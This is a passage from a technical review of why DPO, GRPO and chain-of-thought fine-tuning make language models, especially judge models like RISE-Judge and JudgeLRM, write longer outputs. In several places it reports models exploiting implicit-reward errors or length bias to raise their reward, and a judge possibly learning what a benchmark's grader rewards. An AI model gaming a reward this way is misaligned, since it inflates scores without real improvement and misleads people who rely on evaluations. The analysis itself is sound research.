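Park and colleagues observed this kind of overshoot when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In a set of conversations from Anthropic, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. On the conversations, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data,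 and they kept getting longer with further training. Smaller values of β produced longer answers, which is expected if β limits how far the model can drift.

The derivation predicts the right direction but doesn't explain why a gap of three or four tokens should double the length. To find out, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the DPO models' own answers. They concluded that the models exploit errors in the implicit reward on answers unlike the training data.

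That may be right, but some of the correlation comes from sampling the answers from the DPO model itself. Text sampled from a model is, on average, at least as probable under that model as under any other. The log ratios for a DPO model's own answers therefore tend to be positive, and their sum tends to grow with the number of tokens. This would happen even if DPO had changed only the model's vocabulary and not its answer lengths, so the difference between the two sets of responses is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears.

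Their correction adds α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the logistic function, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths in tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. With α = 0.01, a pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. On the conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected model ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, and its answers were little more than half as long. Much of ordinary DPO's extra length was evidently unnecessary for winning.

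Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a different derivation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They compare how steeply the DPO loss changes with the probability of the chosen response, y_w, and with that of the rejected response, y_l. The ratio of the first slope to the second is π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x) in magnitude. A long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one, so the loss looks much more sensitive to the chosen response when it is the longer of the two. They take this to be the source of verbosity.

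This argument is less convincing than it looks. The huge ratio appears only because the comparison uses raw probabilities, whereas the gradient reaches the model's parameters through log probabilities. The DPO loss is equally sensitive to the two log probabilities, whatever the lengths of the responses. The simpler point that a longer response contributes more terms still holds.

The paper's remedy addresses that simpler point reasonably well by giving less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. In the earlier example, these are the last 100 tokens of the chosen response. In tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, answers were 10–40% shorter than after ordinary DPO, and benchmark results improved.

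Another remedy, SimPO, removes the frozen copy and replaces the sum of log probabilities with their average. Averaging shrinks the incentive but doesn't eliminate it, because a less probable end token lowers the average less in a longer response. In the same example, the gain from halving the stopping probability falls from 0.25 to about 0.0012. But SimPO also uses a larger β. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiments, β was 2.0 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO, which makes the gains about 0.002 and 0.025.

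*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the opposite prediction about ordinary DPO. It argues that summing log probabilities implicitly penalises verbosity, because longer responses have lower log probabilities. But at the start of training, the frozen reference model gives each response the same log probability as the model being trained, so both implicit rewards start at zero regardless of length. The argument would hold for an objective without a reference model.

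Tests of averaging are also hard to interpret. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to its own variant of DPO, and scores fell significantly on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that normalisation also effectively lowers β. Because a lower β weakens the constraint on the model, the drop could have come from that or from the changed role of length.

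Whether DPO makes outputs longer or shorter depends on the preference pairs. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) attribute verbosity to the preference signal rather than the algorithm. They built pairs by scoring explanations partly on whether they logically implied the correct answer, and one of their DPO models wrote more concisely than the SFT model it was meant to improve. This is what the DPO objective predicts when chosen responses are not systematically longer, but it isn't a pure test because the score used for some of the pairs included a small length penalty.

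RISE-Judge's DPO pairs each contained a correct and an incorrect judgment, so the relevant length gap is between those two. Yu and colleagues balanced the lengths of the answers that the judge reads, which helps against length bias but doesn't equalise the lengths of the judgments it writes. If correct judgments happened to be longer, DPO would encourage longer judgments. The researchers also added the SFT loss on the chosen judgments with a weight of 0.2, so this stage still trained the model partly by imitation. As with SFT, this training would affect the length of chat answers only if its effect carried over from judging prompts to chat prompts.

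### Division by length in reinforcement learning

RISE-Judge's training had no RL stage, so arguments about RL apply to other judge models, such as JudgeLRM. Most of these arguments concern group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt. The advantage A of each response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the clipping that limits the size of each update, the objective is

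GRPO objective = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ρᵢ,ₜ

where ρᵢ,ₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Every token in a response has the same advantage, and the factor 1/|yᵢ| divides it by the response's length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this division by response length as a source of length growth. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short one receives a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, training favours longer responses among the wrong ones. Correct answers have a positive advantage, so the division gives more weight per token to short ones and training favours brevity.

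R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers read this as the development of self-reflection. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth might be an artefact of GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL method, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. Replications that used PPO instead of GRPO could therefore have had the same flaw.

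Dr. GRPO corrects the formula by dividing by a constant instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. If the constant is 1,000, every token of both wrong answers receives −0.001, so the 1,000-token answer has a total penalty of 1 and the 100-token answer has a total penalty of 0.1. The original formula gives each a total of 1.

The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Output length rose along with reward under both methods. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Dividing by response length therefore can't account for all of the growth, because outputs still grew under Dr. GRPO, which removes that division.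 How much the division contributes is uncertain, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. That changes how much the model learns from easy and hard questions, which could affect length too.

The per-token weights don't settle whether outputs get longer overall, because they say nothing about the decision to stop. *Cliff* (2026) analyses that decision directly. A response of |y| tokens contains |y| − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop, all with the same advantage. *Cliff* subtracts the stopping advantage from the continuing ones and adds up the results. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total simplifies to

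Net push toward length = Σᵢ Aᵢ · |yᵢ|

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is positive only if correct responses are longer on average than wrong ones. On this view, GRPO amplifies whatever relationship between length and correctness the model already has, and a model can't raise its reward just by padding its responses.

However, *Cliff* leaves out the division by length that caused the dispute. With the division restored, the net push becomes −2 · Σᵢ Aᵢ / |yᵢ|. In a group with two correct answers of 550 tokens and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the advantages are +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The push is 550 + 550 − 100 − 1,000 = 0 without the division and about +0.015, toward longer outputs, with it, mostly because of the strong penalty on stopping after 100 tokens. If both wrong answers had 1,000 tokens, the push with the division would be about −0.003, toward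 shorter outputs.

So the division can lengthen outputs, but it doesn't always. In practice, wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), for example, found this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO. In such cases the calculation usually predicts shorter outputs with or without the division. When outputs grow anyway, the cause is probably something the calculation leaves out, such as the model learning steps that make answers more accurate but take extra words.

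### Disagreement over the size of the effect

The effect on wrong answers is mostly small when measured directly. *R²PO* (2026) compared GRPO models from early and late in training on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at about 212. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) tested a variant that penalises long wrong answers more heavily. With it, wrong answers averaged 739 tokens instead of 748 on one benchmark, and 759 instead of 781 on another. These differences of 1–5% are much smaller than R1-Zero's well-known growth in output length, although the comparisons are too small to rule out a larger effect over longer training.

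In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for a large effect. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. When the model learned only from its correct answers, output length stayed roughly constant. When it also learned from its wrong answers, as in GRPO, the wrong answers first became shorter and then grew substantially, while correct ones grew slightly. They conclude that spreading the advantage evenly over tokens and scaling it by length is the main cause of length growth.

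The experiment supports a role for wrong answers in lengthening outputs, but not the conclusion that the division is responsible. Samineni and colleagues removed the wrong answers from training, which would produce the same result for any process by which wrong answers lengthen outputs. To test the division, they would have needed to keep the wrong answers and change the formula.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that dividing by response length favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, but consider its effect in GRPO "not very significant" because the two preferences roughly balance. They compared GRPO with GSPO, a variant that has the same dependence on length but uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. With otherwise identical settings, GRPO lengthened the responses of a Qwen2.5 vision-language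 model and GSPO shortened them. They argue that this happens because GSPO's clipping discards more tokens from wrong answers than from correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates.

Cancelling the division by length in GSPO made responses grow faster, whereas removing it from GRPO in the 2025 experiment limited growth. The same theory can explain both results if correct answers dominated training in one case and wrong answers in the other. The results are much harder to reconcile with the idea that dividing by length always makes models verbose.

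The training data can also determine whether responses get longer or shorter. With GSPO, the vision-language model's responses became shorter after training on one set of science and mathematics questions, but longer when a harder set of mathematics problems was added. A reward that favours length can have an even larger effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, which the paper attributes to the model exploiting length bias to raise its reward.

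Some developers instead worry that the division holds back long responses. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and averages over all the tokens in a group so that the long responses, which handle the hardest problems, don't receive weaker updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats the division mainly as a cause of verbosity and recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

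Averaging over all tokens has its own bias. If a group contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and the wrong ones are twice as long, they receive twice the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) compared this method with GRPO's original averaging on two models and two training sets. Averaging over all tokens generally worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses varied more in length. GRPO's averaging generally worked better for Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. On one training set, Qwen3-1.7B finished with an accuracy of 44.8% under GRPO's averaging and 43.6% under the alternative. It reached 47.0% when Huang and colleagues averaged over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weighted the two averages by the number of answers of each kind.

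## How judge models answer ordinary requests

We can't tell from the training objectives how much training on long judgments lengthens a model's ordinary answers, so this section examines released judge models. The claim about chain-of-thought SFT rests largely on results from RISE-Judge, which its developers tested on ordinary questions as well as on judging.

### How RISE-Judge learned to judge

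To build the SFT data, Yu and colleagues took questions that already had a better and a worse answer and asked GPT-4o to compare the two step by step. GPT-4o then judged each pair again with the answers in the opposite order, and the researchers kept its judgments only if it picked the better answer both times. They used the questions it got wrong or judged inconsistently for the DPO stage. The SFT model wrote six judgments for each of these questions, and the researchers paired judgments that reached the right verdict with ones that did not. The 32-billion-parameter model used about 20,000 examples in each stage, while the 7-billion-parameter model used about 40,000 for SFT and 33,000 for DPO.

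In one of the SFT examples, a user asks for the word "ravioli" in bold, and both assistants return the same ten-word sentence with different formatting. GPT-4o's judgment is about 270 words long. It checks both answers against the same five criteria, including clarity and coherence, before it discusses the formatting errors that decide the result. But the judge's prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis with detailed explanations of any errors, which is a clear cue to write at length.

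Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the SFT stage with a single problem, finding the remainder when 2004 is divided by 12. Four models judged the same two answers, and only the two that had gone through the SFT stage judged step by step in detail. As printed, their judgments are about 210 and 250 words long, compared with about 150 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 190 for CompassJudger-1-32B, an older judge model. The difference is noticeable but not huge, and one problem can't establish how large it usually is. The detail also didn't guarantee careful checking. Only RISE-Judge reached the right verdict, but it accepted the false equation 2004 = 12 × 167 + 4 along the way, even though 12 × 167 is already 2004.

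The case study leaves out the Instruct model trained with DPO only. That model scored 91.8 on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, compared with 92.7 for the full RISE-Judge, 87.7 for the base model with SFT alone, and 87.0 for the Instruct model without judge training. So a model that already follows instructions can acquire most of RISE-Judge's skill without the SFT stage. The DPO-only model's replies to ordinary requests would have helped to show whether the SFT stage affects their length, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on RewardBench. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because the DPO pairs also consisted of step-by-step judgments.

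To guard against length bias, the researchers made the better answer in each pair equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, but RISE-Judge remained sensitive to how the prompt describes detail. When Zhang and colleagues added a statement to the judging prompt that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct, RISE-Judge-32B's score on RewardBench's difficult chat questions fell by 10.67%. This is weak evidence even of length bias, because a judge that follows an instruction to favour detail may not favour it otherwise.

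The RISE-Judge preprint doesn't report the length of the model's answers to ordinary requests or claim that judge training made them longer. In the abstract of the version for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, Yu and colleagues attribute an improvement in general abilities to complicated judging tasks "with CoT outputs", again without mentioning length. The idea that chain-of-thought SFT made RISE-Judge wordy is therefore an inference from its benchmark scores, which come from two papers that seem to conflict.

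### Scores on ordinary requests

Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between RISE-Judge-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in conversation. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o marked each answer out of ten, RISE-Judge averaged 8.89 and the Instruct model 8.82. The test has only 80 questions, so the gap is fewer than six marks in total and could come from a handful of answers. On AlignBench, a Chinese test marked in the same way, RISE-Judge was slightly behind, at 7.31 against 7.41. If RISE-Judge wrote much longer answers and GPT-4o rewarded the length, both scores would probably have risen. Only one did, which is mild evidence against a large effect, although poorer content could have cancelled out the benefit of extra length.

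Yu and colleagues use the same comparison to claim that judge training improves general abilities. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and chat, RISE-Judge averaged 83.4 and the Instruct model 83.1. But they didn't train the base model on their chat examples alone, so the judgment examples may have contributed little. The base model had probably learned much of what the knowledge tests measure before any of this training.

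Zhang and colleagues reported much worse results for RISE-Judge when they introduced their own judge model, CompassJudger-2. The table gives their scores on IFEval, Arena-Hard and MMLU-Pro. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, Arena-Hard uses a judge to compare answers to difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Con-J is another judge model that its developers trained with DPO.

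| Model | Starting model | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 73.20 | 47.86 | 55.43 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 44.18 | 35.99 | 51.56 |
| Con-J-7B | Qwen2-7B | 54.90 | 23.49 | 44.74 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.49 | 53.49 | 52.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 79.85 | 70.16 | 68.92 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 62.85 | 61.52 | 67.88 |
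| CompassJudger-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.48 | 83.31 | 69.22 |

On IFEval, the smaller RISE-Judge model scored 29 points below the Instruct model of the same size, and the larger one scored 17 points below. On MMLU-Pro, the gaps were only 4 points and 1 point. RISE-Judge therefore answers knowledge questions about as well as the Instruct models but is much worse at following instructions. MT-Bench might not show this, because its judge can give a high mark to a good answer that breaks a formatting rule.

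Zhang and colleagues don't mention length when they discuss these scores. They developed a competing model, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap on IFEval is too large to dismiss.

### Whether long answers explain the low scores

By a rough calculation, broken length limits could explain at most about 25 points of the 29-point IFEval gap between the 7B Instruct model and RISE-Judge-7B. IFEval's prompts contain about one and a half instructions each, and 4 of the 25 instruction types concern length. If all types were equally common, about a quarter of the prompts would include a length instruction. The 25-point figure assumes that the Instruct model passed every one of those prompts and RISE-Judge-7B failed every one.

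Length explains even less of the gap under more realistic assumptions, because wordiness only makes a model fail upper limits. Suppose half the length instructions set an upper limit and the Instruct models pass those prompts at their usual rates. If RISE-Judge failed all of them, which is an extreme assumption, it would lose about 9 points at 7B and 10 at 32B. Those losses are roughly a third of the observed gap for the 7B model and somewhat over half for the 32B model.

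The argument is stronger if the form of a judgment carries over to ordinary answers along with its length. A model that opens with "Let's analyze this step by step" fails an instruction to reply only in JSON, however short the analysis. A concluding verdict breaks an instruction to end with a particular phrase, and each additional sentence is another chance to break an instruction not to use commas. Habits like these could lower the score far more than broken word limits could. They would support the imitation explanation, but shortening the answers wouldn't necessarily fix these habits.

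Results for each type of instruction would help distinguish these possibilities. A wordy model should fail mainly on upper limits on length. A model that carries its judging format into ordinary replies should fail mainly on instructions about the whole answer or its ending. A model with too little practice at following instructions should fail more evenly, including on rules unrelated to length or layout, such as writing in lower case. Zhang and colleagues give only overall scores, but the weights of RISE-Judge are public, so anyone can run the model on the 541 prompts, count the words and read the failures.

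Another possibility is that long reasoning itself makes a model worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) lengthened models' chains of thought by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop reasoning. The models followed instructions less well as the chains grew longer. The experiment used reasoning models, whereas RISE-Judge may not write out any reasoning before an ordinary answer. If it does, a low IFEval score could accompany long reasoning even when the final answer is short enough.

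The Arena-Hard scores are even harder to explain by length. RISE-Judge scored 12 points below the Instruct model at 7B and 9 points below it at 32B, whereas asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score on the same test. Style control doesn't explain gaps this large either, because it lowered the scores of models asked for detail by far fewer points. RISE-Judge's answers may well be longer, but they must also be worse in some other way.

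CompassJudger-2's result looks more like verbosity than RISE-Judge's does. Its 32B version scored 13 points above the Instruct model on Arena-Hard, which could mean that its answers were better, longer or both. Zhang and colleagues had also included judging templates from Arena-Hard and similar tests in the training data, so the model practised applying the kind of criteria that Arena-Hard's judge later used to assess it. It may have learned what that judge rewards. Measuring the length of CompassJudger-2's answers would be at least as informative as measuring the length of RISE-Judge's.

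Con-J adds little evidence. It started from Qwen2, so its gap from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct partly reflects the older base model. It also scored higher than RISE-Judge-7B on IFEval and lower on Arena-Hard, so a single trait such as wordiness is unlikely to explain both models' results.

### CompassJudger-2 and the effect of the starting model

CompassJudger-2 was also trained on chain-of-thought judgments. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated them following a fixed plan that covers what the user wants, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, the reasoning and the verdict. For examples that had only a preference label, Zhang and colleagues generated several judgments and kept those with the correct verdict. After this training, the 7B model scored 1.3 points higher on IFEval than the Instruct model it started from, and the 32B model scored 0.4 points lower. Training on step-by-step judgments therefore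 does not necessarily ruin instruction-following.

CompassJudger-2 differs from RISE-Judge in too many ways to rule out that the judgments harmed RISE-Judge. It started from models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and its developers added general instruction data from CompassJudger-1. They also used an extra loss on the token that gives the verdict, and they had no separate DPO stage. Any of these differences could matter, but the starting model is the most important.

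RISE-Judge had to learn almost everything about ordinary requests from its chat examples. The training data had one chat example for every four judging examples, which gives roughly 4,000 to 10,000 chat examples, depending on whether the ratio covers one stage or both and whether the published totals include the chat data. Alibaba trained the Instruct models at large scale to answer ordinary requests. RISE-Judge-32B's IFEval score of 63 is therefore not very surprising, and the 17-point gap may mostly measure the difference in instruction training.

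The language of the training data could also be a factor. Yu and colleagues set their system to write 60% of the judging instructions in Chinese. RISE-Judge-32B scored 3.0 points higher than the Instruct model on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, and 0.7 points lower on its English counterpart, MMLU. If the chat examples were mostly in Chinese too, RISE-Judge's training included even fewer requests like those in IFEval, which are in English.

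The 7B version of RISE-Judge trained on more judgments than the larger version and fell further behind on IFEval. The extra judgments may have caused the larger gap, but smaller models may also need more examples to learn the same skill, so the 7B model may have learned less from a few thousand chats. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues isolated part of the problem by removing the general instruction data from CompassJudger-2's training. The model's general ability fell, but its judging ability hardly changed. So training mainly on judgments can make a model lose some of its other skills, even if it starts from an Instruct model. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and many kinds of narrow training can cause it, with or without chains of thought. Yu and colleagues included their chat data to prevent it.

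In a separate experiment, however, removing the judgments that the developers had selected because their verdicts were correct reduced performance on Arena-Hard and on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. At least in this model, learning from more judgments went with better answers to other requests, which fits Yu and colleagues' view that the two abilities support each other. Neither experiment measured answer length.

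The most useful missing comparison is with Qwen2.5-32B-Base trained only on RISE-Judge's chat examples. If that model scored close to 80 on IFEval, it would be strong evidence that training on judgments lowered RISE-Judge's score, whereas a score of about 63, the same as RISE-Judge's, would mean that it had not. Comparing the lengths of the two models' answers to the same requests would show directly whether training on judgments made RISE-Judge wordier.

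### The length of a judge's own reasoning

Evidence of length growth is more direct for the reasoning that judges write before a verdict, and it shows that SFT on reasoning examples is not the only possible cause. JudgeLRM was trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct models by reinforcement learning alone, and its outputs still grew longer during training. The 7B version wrote more than the 3B version.

*JudgeLRM* prints an example in which a model trained with SFT wrote a much shorter judgment than JudgeLRM-7B. The models judged two assistants' study notes on American history, one set vague and repetitive and the other a list of dated events. The SFT model, a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on an existing set of judgments, gave both answers 5 out of 10 and explained itself in about 45 words. JudgeLRM-7B wrote about 360 words and gave the vague notes 2 and the list 9, agreeing with the human raters, who preferred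 the list. This is a single, presumably favourable example, and JudgeLRM's prompt asks for detailed step-by-step reasoning, but it fits the prediction that SFT copies the length of its examples.

JudgeLRM's attempt to reward longer reasoning is less informative than its headline result suggests. It gave a bonus of 0.2 for any chain of thought longer than 120 tokens, compared with 2.0 for ranking the two answers correctly. The model was trained with GRPO, so the bonus cancels out if every response in a group exceeds 120 tokens. The judgments printed in the paper are several times that long, so the bonus probably had little direct effect after early training. That left a penalty of 1.0 for reaching the maximum length, which discourages long outputs.

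The loss of about 3% also depends on the measure. F1, which combines the precision of a judge's verdicts with the share of cases it finds, fell from 75.05 to 71.34, but the proportion of verdicts that matched the human label stayed at 78.28%. The most likely explanation is that the judge got worse at recognising a rare outcome, perhaps ties, which make up about a tenth of the test, and slightly better at the rest. The experiment does not suggest that longer reasoning improves judging, but it is not strong evidence of harm either.

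Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *MR. Judge* that SFT on long reasoning made their judge's average response significantly longer, although they don't say by how much. The judge reads images and text and picks the best of several answers. They wanted it to reason at length, but multimodal models wrote poor reasoning, so they used a text-only reasoning model to write the training traces. They gave this model written descriptions of the images and a hint at the correct choice, then removed references to the hint from the traces.

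Reinforcement learning then made the responses even longer. The judge improved at choosing answers for a while but failed more and more often to use the required format. Some responses repeated themselves, and others never finished reasoning. Pi and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's original training included too little long text for it to handle such long outputs. They fixed the problem by giving no reward to responses over a maximum length, which worked best at 1,024 tokens. With this limit, the rewards for accuracy and format both rose steadily.

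The long examples still helped. On VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of this kind, the 7B model scored 70.3% after SFT alone, 72.7% after reinforcement learning alone and 75.5% after both. The 3B model's results ranked the same way, with smaller gaps. So some of the added reasoning was probably useful, and only the excess was harmful. Pi and colleagues also expect reasoning to make a judge less inclined to reward long answers, which is separate from how much the judge itself writes.

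Huang, He and colleagues (2025) doubt that a judge needs so much reasoning. In *Think-J*, they suggest that finding one key factor is usually enough to choose between two answers. They collected 707 difficult comparisons and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judge them. It produced a long reasoning process and a shorter explanation that summarised it. For their main method, they deleted the reasoning and trained on the explanation, an approach they call trace clipping.

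They then compared how well clipped and full traces prepare Llama-3-8B-Instruct for further training. The scores below are for RewardBench, and the DPO column shows results for DPO combined with an SFT loss.

| SFT examples before further training | After DPO | After online RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Full traces | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Clipped traces | 83.2 | 84.1 |

Clipped traces gave the best result under both methods. Online RL after SFT on full traces scored 78.7, which is lower than the score with no SFT examples. In a separate comparison, training on the 1,000 examples with the longest traces gave 74.2, compared with 75.4 for 1,000 random examples. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the longest traces being mostly about code and mathematics, which made the training data less varied.

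This is good evidence that a judge can do well with short reasoning, but it doesn't prove that length caused the worse results. Clipping also replaces a meandering search for the answer with a tidy account of the result, which may be easier to learn. Online RL after full traces may also have had problems with endless outputs, as MR. Judge did.

Removing the traces altogether from the 707 examples, however, made the judge substantially worse, so the result doesn't show that judges can do without explanations. In other comparisons, whether explanations helped depended on the model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, adding explanations raised Llama's RewardBench score from 54.6 to 74.8 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 83.5 to 79.8.

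Trace clipping also allows a fairly easy test of the original claim. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on the full traces and another on the clipped ones, with the same chat examples in both, and then compare the length of their replies to ordinary questions. If training on long judgments makes a model write more in general, the first copy should give longer replies.

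## Training experiments that vary the reasoning examples

Released judge models differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of the reasoning examples by comparing them. Researchers can isolate it in a training experiment by changing only the examples and measuring what the trained model writes. Few studies come close to this, and most of those measure reasoning traces on mathematics problems, whereas the claim about judge models concerns visible answers to ordinary requests.

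### Reasoning in visible answers

The experiment closest to the claim appears in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes Mistral AI's open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has an instruct version for general chat and a separate reasoning version. The developers wanted the instruct models to write longer chains of thought, so they mixed varying proportions of long reasoning traces into the SFT data, paired with system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). A larger share of long traces improved results on science and mathematics tests, but it also made the models reflect excessively, write internal monologues and backtrack, which the developers considered unnatural for a chat model.

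The one printed example solves a problem about number bases. It opens with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", breaks off twice with "Wait", tries a second method, and only then gives the answer, 70. An instruct model has no separate reasoning trace, so the user would see all of this text.

This is good evidence that reasoning examples can change the style of visible answers, because the behaviour increased with the share of long traces. It is weaker evidence about length, since *Ministral 3* gives neither answer lengths nor the proportions in the mix. Second thoughts are also more appropriate in an answer to a mathematics problem than in a reply to a simple everyday question. The report doesn't specify whether the models had one of the special system prompts when they wrote this way. If they did, they were responding to the prompt as trained, and no habit had carried over.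 The developers' complaint suggests that the behaviour also appeared without those prompts, but doesn't prove it.

The traces also differ from the judgments used to train RISE-Judge, which contain little searching or self-correction. If a model picks up a habit from training on judgments, it should be more like adding headings and conclusions than like writing "Wait" to correct itself.

Many released models write out reasoning that nobody requested. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* asked 29 open models to give only the final answers to grade-school math problems. The share of answers longer than 16 tokens ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. These differences presumably come from training, but the study compared finished models, so it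 can't identify which part of training caused them.

Among the long answers that a judge examined, only 63% on the grade-school problems and 44% on a set of logic and language tasks contained a reasoning step. Most of the others only added text. In a separate test, the researchers put five solved problems in the prompt, showing answers but no working, and the share of long answers on the grade-school problems fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Models evidently adopt the format of examples readily, at least when the examples are in the prompt.

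### Long and short reasoning traces

The accidental lengthening in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* came from an attempt to teach the 14-billion-parameter model to stop reasoning before it reached its length limit. It had reached that limit on 60% of problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The developers took 10,709 of the model's overlong reasoning traces, cut each one off at 20,000 tokens, added the marker that closes a trace, and had the model write an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these samples and some of the original SFT data.

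Two other versions of this training help explain the result. A control run replaced the 10,709 long samples with the same number chosen at random from the original data. The other version kept the long samples but, in those samples, trained only on the marker that closes the trace and the token that ends the response. The model therefore learned where to stop without learning to reproduce the reasoning before it. The table gives the percentage of traces still unfinished after 32,768 tokens.

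| Benchmark | Before this training | Random samples (control) | Long samples, all text | Long samples, stopping tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 34.9 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.0 | 24.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |

The rise from 18.2% to 49.6% on GPQA Diamond overstates the effect of the long samples, because the control run also raised the rate, to 30.0%. Every version of this second stage used a longer context than the first stage and included a small amount of reasoning data of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which may be why the control differed from the starting model. Compared with the control, the long samples raised the rate by 15 to 20 points on all four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, where the rate fell compared with the starting model.

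The last two columns are some of the best evidence for the imitation explanation. Both versions were trained on the same data mix, so the difference between them comes from learning to reproduce the long samples' text. Each long sample contains about 20,000 tokens of reasoning, so a model that copied these samples perfectly would have stopped well before the limit. But each sample has only one closing marker, so very little of the training signal in ordinary SFT is about stopping.

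The developers suspect that the model imitated openings such as "Alternatively", but they also saw loops and garbled text in the long samples, so it may have learned to get stuck rather than to reason at greater length. Training only on the stopping tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 35.4%. Using a limit of 30,000 tokens instead kept accuracy at 55.4% and still almost eliminated unfinished traces.

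Conversely, training on short examples can shorten reasoning traces. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two small reasoning models write several solutions to each mathematics problem. They kept the correct solutions of at most 3,500 tokens, trained the models on them with a form of the SFT loss, and repeated the process with fresh solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. These results agree with the earlier derivation that SFT itself favours neither long nor short outputs.

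The effect was much weaker when the examples were refreshed less often. In a second version, the 7-billion-parameter model generated a large batch of solutions and trained on all of it before generating another. The filter for correctness and length was the same, but outputs became only modestly shorter and accuracy dropped substantially. So the effect depends on how closely the examples resemble what the model would currently write, as well as on their length. RISE-Judge's SFT examples were fixed in advance and came from a different model, so they are more like the examples in the second version.

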